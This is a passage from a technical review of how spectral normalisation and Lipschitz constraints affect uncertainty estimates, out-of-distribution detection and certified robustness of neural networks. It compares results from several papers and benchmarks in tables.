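Normalisation changes distance preservation much more than weight decay does, so the regression might struggle to separate *a* from *c*. Wizgall and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the normalised networks. The more normalisation had improved distance preservation, the more it had also improved the uncertainty estimates of the two Laplace methods.

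The same was not true of DEUP or evidential networks, even though their correlation with excess risk rose by as much. DEUP had the largest increases in both distance preservation and correlation with the variance, but the two increases were unrelated across problems. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that normalisation improved uncertainty "through distance preservation", particularly for Laplace methods. Their evidence supports this for the Laplace methods but does not explain the gains of the other two. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not change distance preservation independently of everything else.

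Results across network depths provide some further support. In ordinary training, deeper networks preserved distances less well, and normalisation restored more of what they had lost. For both Laplace methods, normalisation also raised uncertainty more in deeper networks. The theoretical guarantee weakens with depth, so the constraint may be most useful where the guarantee is weakest. However, even the deepest networks here had only four residual blocks, compared with twelve in the network that Liu and colleagues used.

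### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also ran an OOD test in which they trained each method on white wines, described by eleven chemical measurements, and tested how well its uncertainty separated red wines from new white ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, so they added a harder test using only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, about 134 of each. The table gives AUROC.

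| Method | All wines | Wines at equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace, normalised | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Function-space Laplace, ordinary | 0.950 | 0.497 |
| Function-space Laplace, normalised | 0.976 | 0.539 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble, ordinary | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance to the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

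On the full set, normalisation raised last-layer Laplace's score to 0.982, but measuring a wine's distance from the training data gives the same score without a neural network. This works because the eleven chemical measurements give a meaningful distance, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

At equal distances, normalisation still improved last-layer Laplace, which went from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. The gain for function-space Laplace was within the margin of error. Ensembles did best without any constraint, though they too fell far short of the classifier trained on labelled red wines.

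In this harder test, predictions for the red wines warranted more uncertainty. In problems where the exact answer could be calculated, the variance of the plausible values was typically 1.36 times as high for red wines as for the matching white wines. The uncertainty from ensembles was 1.49 times as high for red wines, compared with only 1.04 times for normalised last-layer Laplace and 0.85 times for SNGP. The red wines differed in how their chemical measurements combined, not in their distance from the training data, and distance-based methods largely failed to detect this difference.

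The results also depended on which kinds of uncertainty the score included. When Wizgall and colleagues added the estimated noise in the outcomes to the score, the AUROC of normalised last-layer Laplace on all wines fell from 0.982 to 0.735. A classifier's confidence likewise mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, so a constraint can improve a separate measure of unfamiliarity much more than it improves confidence. These results come from a single pair of datasets, and Wizgall and colleagues present them as an illustration.

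### SNGP with standard settings

The benchmark in *probly* compares whole methods rather than individual components, but it does test how well an independent implementation of SNGP works. The tests use an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one that starts from pretrained weights for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
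|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, but their results differed, so the constraint alone does not determine the outcome. SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four tests. DDU beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10; on ImageNet, it did better on far-OOD images but much worse on near-OOD images.

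These figures don't show that spectral normalisation is harmful. The coefficient for SNGP was 6, large enough that it may have left many layers unchanged. SNGP's score is also the disagreement between 100 predictions sampled from the Gaussian process, whereas an ordinary network makes only one prediction and needs a different score. *probly* generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, but the SNGP paper used a different, wider network.

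Settings seem to matter a lot. *probly* also includes an experiment in which a network repeatedly chooses which examples people should label next. On a task with 26 handwritten letters, described by numerical features, SNGP averaged 29% accuracy over the rounds when it chose examples by disagreement, while an ordinary network that chose at random averaged 93%. DUQ did even worse than SNGP, at 20%. The gap suggests that SNGP barely learned the task. SNGP was among the best methods in the experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, which also used tables of numbers, but they had tuned its coefficient, its number of random features and several other settings for their own data. Although one task is classification and the other regression, someone who adopts SNGP with standard settings cannot count on the published gains.

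### The comparisons side by side

The table below shows the change after adding spectral normalisation, except in the last two rows, which show the change after replacing an ordinary network with full SNGP. Where a cell has two figures, they are in the same order as the datasets or conditions in that row.

| Comparison | Backbone | OOD or shifted data | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary output layer | 28-layer residual network | SVHN (far), trained on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | AUPR | +0.193 / −0.003 |
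| Liu and colleagues, ordinary output layer | same | the other CIFAR dataset (near), trained on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | AUPR | +0.024 / 0.000 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gaussian process layer | same | SVHN (far), trained on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | AUPR | +0.014 / +0.047 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gaussian process layer | same | the other CIFAR dataset (near), trained on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | AUPR | +0.018 / +0.055 |
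| Liu and colleagues, ordinary / Gaussian process layer | BERT | unsupported requests | AUROC | +0.025 / +0.028 |
| Wizgall and colleagues, last-layer Laplace | small residual network | red wine, all / at equal distances | AUROC | +0.049 / +0.156 |
| Wizgall and colleagues, function-space Laplace | small residual network | red wine, all / at equal distances | AUROC | +0.026 / +0.042 |
| Schäfer and colleagues, Bayesian layers | vision transformer | corrupted images | accuracy and confidence | negligible |
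| *probly*, whole method | 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-10, near / far | AUROC | −0.025 / −0.028 |
| *probly*, whole method | 50-layer residual network | ImageNet, near / far | AUROC | −0.025 / −0.012 |

Only Schäfer and colleagues compared confidence directly. They used corrupted images of known classes and normalised only their two new layers. None of the comparisons reports average confidence with and without the constraint on images from outside the known classes.

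Calibration under shift has to be measured separately from OOD detection. Wizgall and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, which found that single-network methods of this kind can detect OOD inputs competitively and still be poorly calibrated when the inputs shift.

### Other explanations for the gains

The regularising effect of spectral normalisation seems to explain part of the gain, but not most of it. In the best test of this, strong weight decay reproduced nearly half of the improvement for the two Laplace methods and about a fifth for DEUP and evidential networks.

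In some tests, adding dropout to the Gaussian process layer gave calibration about as good as adding spectral normalisation, but it did not improve OOD detection. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout cut ECE from 0.175 to 0.100, compared with 0.090 for spectral normalisation. The two were practically equal on chatbot requests, but spectral normalisation was clearly better calibrated on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100. Averaging ten predictions probably accounts for some of dropout's effect on calibration, so these results do not isolate the effect of regularisation. In the OOD detection test, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, AUPR was 0.876 for the Gaussian process layer alone, 0.873 with dropout and 0.923 with spectral normalisation.

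Residual connections also tend to keep different inputs apart, even without a constraint. But they can't explain the differences within the experiments of Liu and colleagues or the weight decay experiment, since the networks had these connections with and without normalisation. They may still be necessary for the constraint to work. Settling that would require training networks without residual connections, both with and without normalisation, and neither experiment included such networks.

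Liu and colleagues point out that DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty can be a poor match for a residual network. A block that computes x + g(x) satisfies the penalty most easily if g(x) shrinks towards zero, but then it passes its input on unchanged and learns nothing. In their tests, DUQ was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on both CIFAR datasets. DUQ also replaces the output layer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

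A Lipschitz constraint can help with or without pretraining. All four versions of BERT started from the same kind of pretrained model, and normalisation still helped the version with a Gaussian process layer. Wizgall and colleagues found gains in networks trained from scratch. Pretraining could still reduce the need for a constraint if it already produces features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but these experiments used different networks and data, so they don't show whether it does. The question matters in practice because starting from ImageNet weights raised LRFormer's AUROC by 0.063, more than spectral normalisation added in any of the image tests except the one with the weak baseline.

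## Whether confidence stays low when an unfamiliar input is perturbed

A network can give low confidence to every OOD image in a test set and still give nearly 100% confidence after a small change to one of them. Hein and colleagues saw the same failure with noise images, though they allowed larger changes. A Lipschitz bound is better suited to this problem than to high confidence on unaltered images, because it limits how much a small change can alter the logits.

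### What a known constant guarantees

Suppose a network gives some class a probability p at an input x. The odds of that class are p/(1 − p), which equals 1 divided by the sum of exp(−m_j) over the other classes, where m_j is the margin over class j. Moving the input by a distance ε raises each margin by at most √2·L·ε, so

new odds ≤ exp(√2·L·ε) · old odds

The same limit holds for every class, so it also limits the confidence, even if the perturbation changes the predicted class.

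The table shows the upper bound on confidence for an OOD image that starts at 0.20, or odds of 0.25, when an attacker can move it by 0.141. It also shows the bound for an OOD image that starts at 0.90.

| L | Largest growth in odds | Ceiling, starting from 0.20 | Ceiling, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 times | 0.234 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 0.65 | 0.985 |
| 34.7 | 1,020 times | 0.996 | 0.9999 |
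| 100 | 470 million times | practically 1 | practically 1 |

The guarantee is strong with L = 1 but almost useless with L = 34.7, the constant that LiST selected for CIFAR-10. The last column shows that the bound preserves low confidence, but something else has to make confidence low first.

### GOOD: a ceiling around each outlier

Outlier Exposure lowers confidence on unfamiliar images, but a small perturbation can raise it again. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) gave an image of a chimpanzee to a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure, and its confidence was 15%. After they changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible, the network labelled the image "dog" with 100% confidence. Such a change moves a CIFAR image by at most 0.55 in Euclidean distance, so the bound on odds implies that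 this network's L is at least about 9.

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) trains a network to have low confidence throughout a small box around each outlier. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker can give it, and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(2a − 3b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − 3b is largest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, which gives 0.9, and smallest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, which gives −0.1. After ReLU, the unit's range is 0 to 0.9, and the next layer takes this range as input.

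The method's upper limits on the output margin between every two classes also limit confidence. If no margin among ten classes can exceed 0.5 anywhere in the box, confidence there is at most 0.155. Training lowers these margin limits directly.

Interval propagation often gives wider ranges than necessary because it treats units as independent. If two units both equal a, and a can vary over a range of width 0.2, their difference is always 0, but the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess builds up with depth, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks.

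The choice of outliers causes another difficulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after they removed the CIFAR images. The version called GOOD100 forces low confidence around all of these outliers, which also lowers confidence on familiar images. GOOD80 therefore applies the certified penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest upper bounds on confidence, and an ordinary penalty to the rest.

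GOOD80 had 12% confidence on the chimpanzee image, with a certificate that no change within the box could raise it above 22.7%. A network with L = 1 that started at 12% would have almost the same upper bound, about 23%. But the L = 1 network in the LiST experiments had 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for GOOD80. GOOD flattens the network only around outliers, whereas a global Lipschitz constant also limits how sharply the network can separate cats from dogs.

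The next table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. For the attacked score, Bitterwolf and colleagues searched each box for the image with the highest confidence. The certified score is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within the box.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.1 | 0.877 | 0.106 | 0 |
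| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 0.966 | 0.880 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 0.940 | 0.414 | 0.380 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 0.755 | 0.589 | 0.569 |

Outlier Exposure had the best score on unaltered images and the worst under attack. GOOD80's certified score was well above 0 but still below 0.5, the value for guessing. GOOD100's certified score was above 0.5, but only because it did much worse on unaltered images. ACET withstood the attacks best, but it has no guarantee against stronger ones.

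Certification worked far better on an easier task. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained GOOD100 on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the certified AUROC was 0.981 for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. Accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.5%.

They also report average confidence on handwritten letters for networks trained on handwritten digits: 91.5% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with Outlier Exposure and 27.1% with GOOD100. GOOD100's confidence on digits remained 98.4%. This is strong evidence that training for low confidence can carry over to a kind of input the network has never seen. The certificate carried over much less well. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, GOOD100's certified AUROC on letters was only 0.033.

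### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD's shallow networks limit its accuracy. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 and got accuracies below 25%. Their alternative, ProoD, uses an ordinary deep network for classification and certifies only a small separate detector, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. Like CCU, ProoD gives weight q to the classifier's prediction and 1 − q to equal probabilities for all classes.

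Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a certified limit of 0.1 on q caps confidence at 0.19.

Meinke and colleagues train ProoD in three steps:

1. Train a five-layer detector to separate familiar images from outliers, using interval propagation to keep q low throughout a box around each outlier.
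2. Raise the detector's output by a constant Δ, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by exp(Δ).
3. Freeze the detector and train the classifier through the mixture, with Outlier Exposure.

The second step is needed because the detector learns from equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, which makes q too low for normal use. But this step weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, it raises a limit of 0.1 on q to 0.69, and the cap on confidence from 0.19 to 0.72.

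ProoD also avoids the rise in confidence toward certainty that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the data. The weights in the detector's last layer are all negative, and the ReLU units feeding it cannot go below zero. If at least one of those units keeps growing along a ray away from the origin, the detector's output falls without limit, so q tends to 0 and confidence tends to 1/K. The proof depends on this condition, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

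Each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the outliers were photographs from OpenImages. ATOM is another method that trains on perturbed outliers. The OOD data are again SVHN.

| Training data, method | Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0 | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 93.4 | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
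| CIFAR-10, ProoD | 95.0 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 77.4 | 0.819 | 0.002 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM | 68.3 | 0.911 | 0.670 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | 77.2 | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy and separates unaltered OOD images from in-distribution ones about as well as Outlier Exposure. Its guarantee is modest on CIFAR-10 and weak on CIFAR-100. On larger photographs of nine types of animal, with flowers as the OOD data, it certified an AUROC of 0.575 with 97.3% accuracy.

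ACET's attacked score of 0.046 is far below the 0.880 in the earlier paper. The networks, outliers and attacks all differed, and Meinke and colleagues found that training ACET or ATOM sometimes produced almost no robustness. Attacks are also an unreliable measure of robustness here, because a network trained to be flat around outliers may have a gradient of exactly zero there. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, even if a high-confidence image is close by. A certified score doesn't depend on the quality of the attack.

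A working detector also needs a threshold. If the operator sets it to accept 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method Meinke and colleagues considered can give a useful guarantee about how many perturbed OOD images it will reject.

### A 1-Lipschitz detector that learns a distance

A Lipschitz bound can certify a detector without interval propagation, provided the detector's score is already low away from the training data. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output the signed distance to the edge of the region the training data occupy. This distance is the detector's score, which is positive inside the region and becomes more negative the farther an input lies outside it.

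The training data contain only one class, so the method must generate its own outliers. It starts from random points and moves them along the network's gradient towards the current edge of the region. It then trains the network to separate the training data from these points, and repeats. In theory, the best 1-Lipschitz function for the method's loss is the signed distance, apart from a small constant. The training therefore determines the function's shape, which a bound on L alone does not.

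Moving an input by ε changes the score by at most ε. An attacker who can move both a familiar and an unfamiliar image by up to ε therefore cannot reverse the order of their scores if the scores are more than 2ε apart. Béthune, Novello and colleagues use this bound to calculate a certified AUROC from the ordinary scores, without running any attacks. They trained on one class at a time and used the other nine as unfamiliar inputs.

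| Distance allowed | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 0.031 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 0.063 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 0.141 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 0.282 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

The digit results are good, and on unaltered digits the detector slightly beat Deep SVDD, a standard one-class method without a certificate, which scored 0.948. On CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD scored 0.648, the detector was barely better than guessing even before any perturbation, so there was little performance to preserve. When Béthune, Novello and colleagues attacked both detectors, theirs was much more robust, especially on CIFAR-10. But when trained on cats and tested on dogs, it scored barely above 0.55, which they attribute to using Euclidean distance between pixels.

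### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive near its training images but provides no certificate. For each image, it searches for the small perturbation that increases the loss most, then trains the network to give the perturbed image the original label. It therefore offers an indirect test of whether lower sensitivity reduces confidence on OOD inputs.

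Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) ran this test in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* and, unusually, reported average OOD confidence. They first applied temperature scaling to every network, so differences in calibration on familiar images should not dominate the comparison. Their method, RATIO, combines adversarial training on familiar images with adversarial training for low confidence on outliers. The attacks could move each OOD image by a distance of up to 1.

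| Training data, method | Accuracy (%) | Average OOD confidence | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.2 | 0.620 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 90.8 | 0.558 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO | 93.5 | 0.339 | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 97.3 | 0.615 | 0.969 | 0.085 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 94.4 | 0.671 | 0.910 | 0.511 |
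| SVHN, RATIO | 96.8 | 0.111 | 0.999 | 0.975 |

Adversarial training made detection much harder to attack, as expected from lower sensitivity, but it reduced average OOD confidence only slightly on CIFAR-10 and increased it on SVHN. With half the perturbation size, it did reduce confidence on SVHN, to 0.491. Large reductions came only from methods that also trained for low confidence on outliers. This supports the view that low sensitivity and low confidence are separate properties, and that a network needs training for both.

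*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports more favourable results for familiar images. It compares 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were less confident when they made mistakes, on both clean and attacked images. Under a gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right. Under an attack that makes random changes, which none of the networks had trained on, confidence could be used to tell mistakes from correct predictions about equally well in both groups.

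Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.19 for the others. The first figure is too high for the usual form of ECE. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which is normally around 5% on this dataset. Their formula includes an exponent that can give extra weight to the largest errors, which may explain the figure. Their main experiments include no images from outside the known classes, so they don't contradict the results of Augustin and colleagues.

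### Work since 2025

Recent Lipschitz certificates mostly concern perturbed versions of familiar inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a system refuses every adversarial input within a chosen distance of a clean one, though the system also refuses some clean inputs. A simple rule can give this kind of guarantee. If a perturbation of size ε changes the predicted class, the new class can lead the old one by at most √2·L·ε, so refusing every input with a margin no larger than that catches every successful attack. The rule also refuses clean inputs with margins that small, but it accepts any OOD image with a larger margin, whether or not the image has been perturbed.

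*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's known Lipschitz constant to make conformal prediction robust to attacks. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The constant limits how much an attack can change the scores that decide which labels enter the set, and the method takes little enough computation to use on ImageNet. But the guarantee assumes that the original input comes from the same source as the calibration data, so it doesn't cover a photograph of an object that none of the labels describes.

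Work on OOD detectors still relies mainly on training against attacks. *HALO* (2025) argues that adversarial training for classification is not enough, and that a detector must be trained on attacks against both familiar images and outliers. Its motivating example is a two-dimensional problem with two familiar classes and two regions of outliers, where perfect robust classification and detection are both possible. HALO's argument agrees with the results for RATIO five years earlier.

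The detector in *RODEO* (2025) still performs much worse under attack. In tests where some classes of a dataset were familiar and others were new, it averaged 83.7% on unaltered inputs and 63.5% under attack. Another method scored 86.5% on unaltered inputs but only 0.3% under attack. RODEO's 63.5% was measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) is a more recent paper on the problem.
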